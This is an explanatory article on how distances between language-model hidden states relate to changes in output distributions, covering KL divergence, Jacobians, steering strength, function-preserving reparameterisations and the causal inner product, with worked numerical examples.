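# Distances between neural network representations and changes in model output

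## Hidden states, output distributions and how change in each is measured

A neural network turns an input into an output through intermediate vectors, long lists of numbers whose meaning no programmer assigned. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how such networks arrive at their outputs, routinely compare these vectors to judge whether two are nearly the same or whether a change to one is large or small. They usually measure straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which is easy to compute but only loosely related to the network's behaviour. A step of a given length can leave the output almost unchanged or alter it completely. Researchers have proposed several competing answers to why this happens and which measure of distance would work better, mostly by studying language models.

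### From a token to a probability distribution

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. For example, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" with Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The model first looks up the embedding of the last token, "very", in a table. This embedding is a vector of 896 numbers, and it is the same whatever text comes before "very".

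Qwen2-0.5B is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and has 24 layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, which is how "house" and "street" come to bear on "very". The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer ℓ computes

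hℓ = hℓ₋₁ + (attention update) + (feed-forward update).

The residual stream is the running vector to which every layer adds its result. Its value at a given layer and position is a hidden state, also called an activation or a representation.

After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the hidden state to a roughly standard size. The model then scores every token in the vocabulary. Each token has an unembedding vector of the same length as the hidden state, and the dot product of this vector with the normalised hidden state is the token's score, or logit. Logits can be any real numbers, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. These probabilities form the output distribution, or next-token distribution. For the prompt about the house, the most probable next token is "quiet". Only the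 differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

Suppose a toy model has two dimensions and three tokens, and its final hidden state, after normalisation, changes from (2, 1) to (2, −2).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
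|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.665 | 2 | 0.867 |
| dark | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.245 | −2 | 0.016 |
| old | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.117 |

The logits of "quiet" and "old" do not change, but both tokens become more probable because "dark" has lost most of its probability and the probabilities must sum to one.

### Distances between hidden states and between outputs

The Euclidean distance between two hidden states h and h′, written ‖h′ − h‖, is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. In the toy model it is 3. Cosine distance is one minus the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, here 1 − 2/(√5 × √8), or about 0.68. It depends only on direction, so it is zero for any two vectors that point the same way, whatever their lengths. Ignoring length is appropriate just before the final normalisation, where doubling the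 residual stream has practically no effect on the output because normalisation removes the extra length. Just after normalisation, cosine distance can miss a change that affects the output. Doubling (2, 1) to (4, 2) there would raise the probability of "quiet" from 0.665 to 0.867, but the cosine distance would be zero.

For output distributions the most common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions p and q it is

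KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)],

with the sum running over all tokens y. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Taking p as the distribution before the change and q as the one after it, the three tokens contribute −0.18, 0.67 and −0.02, for a total of 0.47 nats. Nearly all of this comes from "dark", whose probability fell by a factor of about fifteen. In the other direction, KL(q‖p) is only 0.22, because the weights now come from q, which gives "dark" almost no weight. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the strict sense. Where the order of the two distributions should not matter, researchers often use a symmetric version, the average of both directions, which is 0.34 in this case.

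Total variation is simpler. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) defines it as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here is half of 0.202 + 0.229 + 0.027, or 0.23. This is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any token or set of tokens. Total variation cannot exceed one, whereas KL divergence has no upper limit, and the two can rank changes differently. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, that token adds at most about 0.01 to total variation and about 0.05 to KL divergence. Researchers will probably prefer KL divergence if they care about rare outputs, but may not if they care only about what the model usually writes.

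### Perturbation experiments and the Jacobian

To find out how hidden states and outputs are connected, researchers alter a hidden state and observe how the output changes. In a typical perturbation experiment, the researcher runs the model on a prompt and records the output distribution and the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. The researcher then runs the same prompt again, replaces that hidden state with an altered version, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. Since the prompt and the weights are the same in both runs, any difference between the two outputs comes from the alteration.

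In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) perturbed the hidden states of GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states. They used ten-token passages of web text and altered the residual stream at the last token position, near the start of the network, increasing the size of the change step by step. In some runs they moved the hidden state along a straight line, and in others they rotated it while keeping its length constant, so the size of the perturbation was an angle instead of a distance. They measured the effect on the output by KL divergence, and the effect on a late layer by Euclidean distance and cosine similarity.

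Janiak and colleagues moved the hidden state in a straight line from one prompt's to another's, instead of in an arbitrary direction. They took the hidden states after the first layer for a prompt ending in "was very" (A) and the same prompt ending in "was in" (B), and replaced A with A + α(B − A) for fifty values of α between 0 and 1. They mainly measured the Euclidean distance between final-layer hidden states, before the unembedding. This is a distance between representations, not between output distributions, so some of the doubts about Euclidean distance that such experiments might be meant to settle apply here too. They also checked it against the gap between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions, which changed in a similar pattern.

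The Jacobian approximates the effect of a small perturbation. It is the matrix of derivatives that gives the rate at which each number in a later layer changes with each number in an earlier one. Suppose a layer turns (a, b) into (ab, a + 3b). The derivatives of the first output with respect to a and b are b and a, and those of the second are 1 and 3. At the point (2, 1), the Jacobian J therefore has rows (1, 2) and (1, 3). Multiplying J by a small step (0.1, 0.1) predicts an output change of (0.3, 0.4), which is close to the true change of (0.31, 0.4). For a step ten times longer, (1, 1), the prediction is less accurate: it gives (3, 4), while the true change is (4, 4). The Jacobian also varies from point to point. At (5, 1) its first row would be (1, 5), so the same small step would have a larger effect.

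In a transformer, a small change δh to a hidden state reaches the final layer as approximately J δh, where J now covers all the layers in between. *FishBack* (2026) uses this relation to measure an intervention at an early layer by its effect on the prediction. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) consider the Jacobian from the embeddings of a whole message to the logits, which has more than a billion entries per prompt for a current vocabulary. They never build this matrix, since automatic differentiation gives its product with any chosen step in a single pass through the model.

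### Where researchers rely on distances

Interpretability research uses distances between hidden states for several purposes, often without much discussion. One is to evaluate reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compares the original and reconstructed vectors by cosine similarity and by squared error relative to the variance of the hidden states, where zero is perfect and one is no better than always guessing the average. It also reports the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and those it makes when the reconstruction replaces the hidden state.

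*SAEBench* (2025) includes a related score, loss recovered, which is based on the model's prediction loss, the average of −ln of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the loss is 3 nats with the original hidden states, 10 with zeros in their place and 3.7 with the reconstructions, the reconstructions avoid (10 − 3.7)/(10 − 3), or 90%, of the increase in loss that the zeros cause. This score reflects the model's output more directly than squared error does, but it depends only on the probability of the correct token, so a reconstruction could score perfectly while redistributing probability among all the other tokens.

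Steering a model means changing its hidden states during a run so that the output shows more or less of some concept, usually by adding a multiple α of a fixed vector v. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, point out that the intended behaviour does not appear when α is too small, and that the model's performance collapses when α is too large. The relative size of the change for a given α also varies, because hidden states differ in length between layers and between models. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of switching a model's output from one language to another, therefore divides the length of the change by the length of the original hidden state, ‖h′ − h‖/‖h‖. Many of its effective settings had modest values of this ratio, while degenerate text was more common at large values. The ratio puts different layers on a common scale,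 but it is still based on Euclidean length and does not reflect direction.

Researchers also compare prompts, for instance to find which rewordings of a customer's question would change a chatbot's reply. Cavanagh and colleagues made 50 versions of each of 200 messages to a fictional bank by replacing one token at a time. Within each set, the Euclidean distances between versions were nearly equal, with a typical spread of about 15% around the average for the model Qwen3-0.6B. But some substitutions changed the next-token distribution drastically while others were harmless, so the distance could hardly predict how much a substitution would change the output.

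Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, connect comparison between models with practical work such as joining parts of separately trained networks or training one model to imitate another. The Euclidean distance between hidden states from two models is undefined if one model uses 768 numbers and the other 1,024. Even when the widths match, the coordinates may not correspond. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, stresses that a network can compute exactly the same function after any invertible linear change of its internal coordinates if later layers compensate, and such a change generally alters Euclidean distances.

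Two questions are easy to confuse: how far one model's output distribution moves when a hidden state moves, and whether two models with similar output distributions have similar hidden states. Answering one does not answer the other. On the second question, Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while no linear transformation makes their hidden states match. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) obtains a guarantee of similarity by measuring closeness between the models' logits instead.

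### Four accounts of the right geometry

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) replaces the ordinary dot product with another inner product that is the same at every point. Under this inner product, concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are at right angles. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) treats two hidden states as close when they produce similar output distributions. For small steps, this leads to the Fisher metric, a measure of length that varies from point to point. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) starts from the observation that the hidden states for a concept such as the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve or curved surface, and relates differences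 in meaning to distance along it. Janiak and colleagues, building on experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel, describe the space as made up of stable regions, within which the output hardly changes, and sharp boundaries, where a small step can change it a great deal.

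## Why equal Euclidean distances produce unequal output changes

Two steps of equal length through a network's hidden states can affect the output differently for at least four reasons. The model may be so confident at the starting point that a moderate step makes little difference. The step may point in a direction that has little effect on later layers. The coordinates used to measure the step's length may be partly arbitrary. The logits may also change far more steeply in some places than in others, including places where the model is confident.

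### Confidence

The simplest case has only two possible tokens. Let the logit gap m be the first token's logit minus the second's. Softmax then gives the first token the probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

At the last layer, after the final normalisation, m is the dot product of the hidden state with w₁ − w₂, the difference between the two unembedding vectors. If this difference has length one, moving the hidden state a distance of one along it changes m by exactly one, wherever the step starts. The effect on the output depends heavily on the starting point:

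| Logit gap | Euclidean distance | Probability of first token | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.500 to 0.731 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 to −0.5 | 1 | 0.622 to 0.378 | 0.12 |
| 8 to 9 | 1 | 0.99966 to 0.99988 | 0.00012 |
| 8 to 20 | 12 | 0.99966 to 0.999999998 | 0.0037 |

Increasing m from 0 to 1 changes the probabilities about a thousand times as much as increasing it from 8 to 9. Moving from 0.5 to −0.5 crosses the decision boundary at m = 0, so the most probable token changes. Moving from 8 to 20 is twelve times as long a step, but it leaves the most probable token unchanged and shifts only about 0.03% of the probability.

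The reason lies in how KL divergence depends on m. Write A(m) for ln(1 + e^m). The two log-probabilities are then ln p = m − A(m) and ln(1 − p) = −A(m). Putting these into the definition of KL divergence gives, for a step from m to m + δ,

KL = A(m + δ) − A(m) − pδ.

The derivative of A is p, and the derivative of p is p(1 − p). For small δ, A(m + δ) is therefore close to A(m) + pδ + ½p(1 − p)δ², and after cancellation

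KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p) δ².

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at the decision boundary, where it equals ¼. When the gap m is large, the factor is close to e^(−m), so increasing m by one divides it by about 2.7. For a step of one from m = 0, the formula gives 0.125, close to the true 0.120. For the same step from m = 8, it gives 0.00017 against a true 0.00012, because the factor falls by nearly two thirds during the step. The formula is unreliable for long steps. For example, a step of length 12 from m = 8 to m = −4 would cross the boundary and reverse the prediction. With more than two tokens, a matrix replaces p(1 − p), which leads to the Fisher metric.

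KL divergence can be similar for steps that change the top token and steps that don't. A step from 0.5 to 1.5 keeps the same top token but still produces 0.10 nats, nearly as much as the step from 0.5 to −0.5, which changes it. If the model always outputs its most probable token, only the step to −0.5 changes what it writes.

### Direction

In the two-token case, a step at right angles to w₁ − w₂ leaves m unchanged however long it is. At an earlier layer the same role falls to the gradient g, the vector of rates at which the logit gap changes with each entry of the hidden state. In terms of the Jacobian, g = Jᵀ(w₁ − w₂). If θ is the angle between g and a small step δh, the gap changes by about ‖g‖ ‖δh‖ cos θ, and so

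KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p) ‖g‖² ‖δh‖² cos²θ.

Euclidean distance measures only ‖δh‖, the length of the step. The other factors depend on the model's confidence, how strongly the later layers amplify the step, and the step's direction. The KL divergence scales with the square of the amplification. Suppose two steps start with equal lengths and reach the final layer at the same angle to w₁ − w₂, but one has become ten times longer and the other ten times shorter. Their KL divergences then differ by a factor of 10,000.

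Direction is especially important in high dimensions. For a random direction in d dimensions, cos²θ averages 1/d. If only two tokens mattered, a small random perturbation in GPT-2-small, where d is 768, would have on average 1/768 of the effect of an equally long step along g. A random step of the same length is therefore a very weak baseline for a step chosen for its effect.

Some directions have no effect on the output probabilities. One example is a direction that raises every logit equally, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The earlier toy model with the tokens "quiet", "dark" and "old" has such a direction if each unembedding vector is given a third coordinate of 1, making the vectors (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). At the hidden state (2, 1, 0), the logits are still 2, 1 and 0. The step (0, 0, 3) raises them to 5, 4 and 3 and changes no probability, while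 the equally long step (0, −3, 0) produces the change of 0.47 nats found earlier.

Euclidean distance between raw logits would be misleading here too, because the harmless step moves them by 3√3, or about 5.2. Logit distance avoids this by first subtracting the mean from each set of logits. Picozzi also removes common shifts this way before analysing the unembedding vectors, and notes that directions with no effect on the probabilities are, by construction, undetectable in the output.

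Normalisation creates another direction in which a hidden state can move without changing the output. The two usual kinds are RMSNorm, which divides a hidden state by the root mean square of its entries, and LayerNorm, which *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites as subtracting the mean of the entries and then applying RMSNorm. Every layer of GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to the residual stream before using it, so adding the same number to all the entries has no effect downstream. For example, adding 1 to each of the 768 entries in GPT-2-small moves the hidden state by √768, or about 28, without changing the output. In a model with RMSNorm, the same step would generally change the output.

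### Choice of coordinates

The length of a step also depends on the coordinates a network happens to use for its hidden states. For example, a hidden layer might have two ReLU neurons, each of which outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The next layer adds the two outputs, with weights (1, 1), to produce the logit gap. Three inputs give the hidden states P = (0, 0), Q = (1, 0) and R = (0, 2), so their logit gaps are 0, 1 and 2.

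Now suppose we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by 4 and the second's by ¼, and change the outgoing weights to (¼, 4) to compensate. The hidden states become (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, ½), but the gaps are still 0, 1 and 2, and the network gives the same output as before for every input. The distance from P to Q has risen from 1 to 4 and the distance from P to R has fallen from 2 to ½, so P's nearest neighbour is now R instead of Q.

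The same is true of any invertible linear change that the next weights undo. If h becomes Ah and the next weights W become WA⁻¹, the product WA⁻¹Ah is still Wh, but the squared length of a step δh changes from δhᵀδh to δhᵀAᵀA δh. Picozzi uses this to prove that a network's behaviour does not determine a unique Euclidean geometry for its hidden states. Distances keep their proportions only if A acts as a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform scaling on the directions that the hidden states span. In a numerical test, Picozzi stretched some directions up to 10,000 times as much as others. The geometry of the outputs stayed the same to machine precision, while measures of similarity between hidden states degraded.

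Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried this on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The transformation changed no predictions and altered the logits by at most 0.000015, but the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the transformation using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members across both sets. The average index was 0.72, and it was almost the same for a second network trained on small photographs. For two sets of ten, an index of 0.72 means that about eight members are the same, so Cain's conclusion that about 28% of the neighbours changed overstates the effect.

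Mild changes of coordinates may matter little. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) reports a test on ten short training runs that rescaled each of 32 hidden units by a factor between 0.5 and 2 and adjusted the output weights to compensate. The rescaling changed a measure of how winding the representation's path was during training by only 2.4% on average. Rotating or reordering the units left the measure unchanged.

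Standard architectures can express only some of these rewritings in their own weights. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) notes that one can always reorder the neurons of a layer, and that in ReLU networks one can also rescale each neuron by a positive factor, as in the example above. A general matrix A would mix neurons, and applying a ReLU to a mixture is not the same as mixing the ReLU outputs.

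Normalisation is the main constraint on how a transformer's residual stream can be transformed without changing the model's output. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries, which rotation preserves but uneven stretching changes. It also multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Karasan (2026) explains in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that any rotation of the stream is possible once these gains have been merged into the neighbouring weights. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so it allows only rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed.

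Even fewer changes to the representation preserve the output if the gains stay where they are in released models. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that RMSNorm then generally allows only reordering the entries and flipping their signs individually, while LayerNorm allows reordering and flipping all the signs at once. In seven models, permitted changes moved the logits by no more than 0.00013. Flipping signs individually in GPT-2, which its LayerNorm does not allow, produced an error of about 106.

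Attention heads allow a much wider range of changes that leave their output the same. In the original design, a head computes its scores as dot products between query and key vectors, so multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every score unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes a similar freedom for the value vectors, the content a head passes on.

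| Where the vectors are | Changes that the weights can undo | Euclidean distances |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU layer | Reordering neurons, rescaling each by a positive factor | Can change |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations and reflections | Preserved |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Rotations and reflections that respect the mean direction | Preserved |
| Queries, keys and values in an attention head | Any invertible linear change | Can change |

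Uniformly rescaling everything added to the residual stream also has almost no effect on the output, but it multiplies all distances by the same factor. The argument from coordinates is therefore much weaker for the residual stream, where most language model experiments are done, than Picozzi's general statement might suggest. If a distance is meant to describe the network's function, it is reasonable to require that it stay the same under every rewriting that preserves the function, including those the architecture cannot express. But Euclidean distance in the residual stream is well defined for a particular trained network, and its problems there come from confidence, direction and steepness.

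Rotation alone can change measures that depend on individual entries. Karasan examined a procedure that estimates how many dimensions a set of hidden states occupies by comparing them with copies in which each coordinate is shuffled separately. In a controlled comparison, a change of coordinates that preserved the model's function altered the estimate for 1,141 of 1,200 texts.

### Steep changes near a confident point

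A small perturbation can be harmful even where the model is confident. Confidence makes the factor p(1 − p) small, but the full formula also contains ‖g‖², which the definition of confidence does not limit.

*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small prediction loss at a point where its local Lipschitz constant is also arbitrarily large. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of logit change to input change, ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖/‖x₁ − x₂‖, over all pairs of points within some radius.

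The construction needs only two classes. Choose a point x₀ and a direction u of length one, and let the logits at any point z be

f₁(z) = A − n (z − x₀)·u and f₂(z) = 0.

At x₀ the margin is A and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−A)), which approaches zero as A grows. Moving a distance t along u changes the first logit by −nt, so the Lipschitz constant is at least n. We can choose the confidence, set by A, independently of the steepness, set by n. With A = 8 and n = 1, the model gives the first class a probability of 0.99966 at x₀, and the decision boundary is a distance of 8 away along u. With A = 8 and n = 1,000, the probability at x₀ is the same, but the boundary is 0.008 away, and at a distance of 0.016 the probability is 0.0003.

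This result shows what is possible, since the height and slope of a linear function can vary separately, but it does not show that trained networks have steep slopes next to confident points. A large Lipschitz constant for the logits also does not guarantee a sensitive output. With A = 8,000 and n = 1,000, the slope is as steep as before, but the boundary is again 8 away and the probabilities hardly move until the perturbation comes close to it. Whether the prediction changes depends on the distance to the boundary, A/n.

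Asante and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that local variation matters in practice. They trained image classifiers to resist perturbations designed to mislead them, applying the computationally intensive part of the training to only a fifth of the examples. On CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy under attack was 38.5% when they chose the examples whose logits changed most under cropping, flipping and similar alterations, and 31.9% when they chose by margin. This suggests that margins leave out useful information. However, a flipped image can be far from the original in Euclidean distance, so the change in logits does not cleanly measure the slope near the original.

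In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) studied distance to the boundary directly. They trained only a linear classifier, or head, on top of pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn images or text into vectors. They estimated the distance from a vector z to the boundary by dividing the gap between its top two logits by the length of that gap's gradient. This estimate is A/n in the construction above. They also measured local data support, the distance from z to the twentieth-nearest example of the runner-up class. They then used a search to move each vector towards the runner-up class, within a fixed Euclidean radius and number of steps, and recorded whether the prediction flipped.

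Encoders with nearly equal accuracy differed widely in the share of predictions that flipped under perturbations of the same Euclidean radius. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, two encoders differed by 0.01 in accuracy and by 0.65 in flip rate. In the closest-matched pairs on the other four datasets, accuracy differed by at most 0.02 and flip rate by 0.15 to 0.53. But the encoders' vectors may have quite different scales, so part of the gap in flip rate could reflect scale rather than how close the vectors are to decision boundaries relative to their size.

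Experiments with a single encoder avoid this difficulty. Gemou and colleagues retrained the head several times on the same vectors, changing only its random starting weights. For film reviews encoded by the language model BERT, accuracy was the same to two decimal places, but the flip rate varied by 0.33. The flip rate varied most, by 0.59, for a combination of image and text encoders on film posters and plot summaries, where accuracy varied by 0.02. The smallest range was 0.06. Changing the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, shifted the average distance to the boundary. Flips became rarer as that distance grew, again with little change in accuracy. The search may also contribute to these differences, because with a linear head each step is proportional to the head's weights, so the search moves more slowly when the weights are small.

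Distance to the boundary predicted flips on unseen examples much better than accuracy or loss did, and adding local data support improved the predictions further. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of how far a model's predictions are from changing. Some searches crossed a boundary but ended far from any real example of the new class, so a short path to a different output may pass through vectors that the encoder rarely or never produces. Because the heads are linear, the logit gap between two given classes has the same slope everywhere, so these experiments cannot detect the sudden local steepening that a deep network might have.

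## The case for a flat space with one fixed inner product

In a flat space, the length of a step depends on its size and direction but not on where it starts. A single symmetric matrix M defines every length and angle. The inner product of steps a and b is aᵀMb, so the squared length of a is aᵀMa. Euclidean distance is the special case where M is the identity matrix. Any other M stretches the space by fixed amounts along fixed directions, so a researcher can compute it once and use it for every prompt. Linear operations on hidden states work surprisingly often, which is the main reason to take such a simple geometry seriously. Researchers can frequently read a concept from a hidden state with a weighted sum of its coordinates, or change the concept by adding the same vector to every hidden state.

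### The linear representation hypothesis

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the modern hypothesis to a 2022 proposal by Elhage and colleagues that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The strong version, that networks represent all features this way, is probably false, since some models place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version, that they represent some features this way, is hard to refute, because a failure for one feature implies nothing about other features. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend stating the hypothesis for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

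Park and colleagues divided the hypothesis into three claims about a concept with two values, such as male and female. The subspace claim is that the vectors between words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", point in the same direction. The measurement claim is that a linear probe, a fixed set of weights applied to the hidden state, gives the log-odds of the concept. The intervention claim is that adding a fixed vector to the hidden state changes the concept without changing others.

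The evidence for measurement is good but depends on how researchers define the feature. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on Othello games, in which linear probes told black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) estimates a truthfulness direction in LLaMA-2 7B Chat from six questions with right and wrong answers. Choosing answers by this direction gave 59.7% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around tempting falsehoods, compared with 31.0% when the model answered in the standard way. As evidence for intervention, Lee and colleagues cite a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing its activation made the model write about the bridge.

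The success of linear methods does not determine M. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the usual forms of the hypothesis need no inner product, although cosines and lengths do. If a change of coordinates turns h into Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same reading. Converting a probe into a steering vector therefore requires an inner product.

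### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues chose an inner product by requiring that causally separable concepts, those that can vary independently, be at right angles. Language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female.

Suppose these four tokens have the unembedding vectors (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1). The gender direction is u = (2, 0) in both languages, and the English-to-French direction is v = (1, 1) for both genders. Under the ordinary dot product, u and v are 45° apart. Adding half of u to the final hidden state raises the four logits by 0, 2, 1 and 3, so it raises the odds of French words as well as female ones. Adding (1, −1) instead raises them by 0, 2, 0 and 2, which raises the odds of female over male words without changing the odds of French over English within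 each gender.

In general, a steering vector s for gender must satisfy sᵀu > 0, and sᵀv = 0 for every separable concept v. If u and v are orthogonal under M, meaning uᵀMv = 0, then s = Mu satisfies both conditions, even if u and v are not orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with "cat" and "happy" features whose vectors are not orthogonal. Probes still recover both perfectly, because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's vector.

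To find M, take as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions, scale their directions to length one under M, and make them the columns of a matrix G. Orthogonality then means GᵀMG = I, so M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹. Park and colleagues add an assumption about vocabulary: if someone draws a token uniformly at random, learning that it is French reveals little about its gender. The scores sᵀw that a random token's unembedding vector w receives for two separable concepts should therefore be uncorrelated. Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every token counted equally. Since the steering vectors are the columns of MG, the matrix GᵀMCMG must be diagonal. Calling it E and substituting for M gives

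C = GEGᵀ.

If E is the identity, then C = GGᵀ, so M = C⁻¹. In the example, C has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and C⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). This gives uᵀC⁻¹v = 0 and C⁻¹u = (2, −2), which points in the direction that changed gender alone.

The entries of E are the variances of the concepts' scores across the vocabulary, and setting them all to one is a convention. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing E. The argument therefore establishes the right angles between concepts but not their relative lengths, which are needed to compare the sizes of perturbations.

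Whitening multiplies every unembedding vector by C^(−1/2), which makes their covariance the identity. The ordinary dot product of two whitened vectors equals the causal inner product of the original vectors. To keep the logits the same, hidden states must be multiplied by C^(1/2).

### The original test and later doubts

Park and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096-dimensional hidden states. They used 27 concepts, each defined by 4 to 63 word pairs. For 26 of them, the difference between the words in a pair aligned much better with the average difference for the other pairs than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between thing and part, such as "bus" and "seats". Most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, while related ones, such as different verb endings, formed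 visible groups.

They also steered 15 contexts in which the most likely next word was "king", adding αC⁻¹u with α up to 0.4. The male-to-female vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing those of "King" against "king". After "Long live the", "queen" became the top prediction. The 15 contexts are less varied evidence than they seem, because logits are linear in the final hidden state, so adding a given vector shifts the log-odds between two given tokens by the same amount in every context.

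The near-orthogonality is also weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of later work that uses the same whitening, shows that even random, untrained unembedding vectors have much the same geometry after whitening. Some of the grouping may also occur because related concepts share words. For example, the pairs for "accepts" and "accepted" both subtract the vector for "accept".

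In LLaMA-2, the choice of inner product made only a moderate difference. Park and colleagues were surprised to find that most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product as well as the causal inner product, though the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many others. Nguyen and Leng obtained almost the same concept directions with and without whitening in two LLaMA-2 Chat models, whose unembedding vectors vary by similar amounts in most directions. In Gemma-2B, however, only the causal inner product separated the concepts.

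Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether whitening helps to carry a concept direction from one language to another. In 17 models and four language pairs, they looked for the rotation that best matched the two languages' vectors, with and without whitening them first. Whitening did better in 50.3% of the comparisons. A version that kept the variances in the covariance matrix but randomised its directions did better in 51.0%, so the real directions brought no detectable benefit. But the procedure they describe multiplies concept directions from hidden states by the inverse square root of the unembedding covariance. In the theory behind the causal inner product, that transformation is correct for unembedding vectors, while hidden states need the square root. The result therefore counts against this procedure more than against the causal inner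 product.

Acharya and colleagues also found that concept directions from hidden states lay mostly in directions where the unembedding vectors vary little, while differences between unembedding vectors lay mostly in high-variance directions. This finding fits the theory better, since C⁻¹ in the formula s = C⁻¹u shrinks the high-variance parts of u the most. Linear probes fit less well, because they should resemble u but also lay in low-variance directions in the models where they could be trained.

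### Cosine similarity and its arbitrariness

Cosine similarity also relies on a fixed inner product. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that it can be arbitrary even when a model's predictions are fixed. The paper analysed linear recommender models, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. As in the earlier ReLU example, rescaling a coordinate of the user vectors and applying the inverse rescaling to the item vectors changes the cosines between items but not the predictions. Under one common training objective, all such rescalings are equally good solutions. In an extreme case with as many dimensions as items, one such solution makes the cosine between any two different items zero.

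A second common objective penalises large user vectors and large item vectors separately, which makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues note that uniqueness does not guarantee that the cosines reflect similarity in meaning. In simulated data on 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, item cosines looked very different depending on the rescaling. Steck and colleagues expected deep networks to have similar problems, although their proofs cover only linear models.

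Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but attributes the problem to the training objective, and proposes keeping the vectors at length one throughout training, as many models for comparing images or sentences do. Normalising only after training does not solve the problem, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected the angles. However, the proof that this constraint rules out every rescaling has a gap. Four vectors at (±0.71, ±0.71) still have length one after the first coordinate is multiplied by √1.5 and the second by √0.5, yet the cosine between (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) rises from 0 to 0.5. Such arrangements are special, so the remedy should usually work, but standard language models do not constrain their unembedding vectors to length one.

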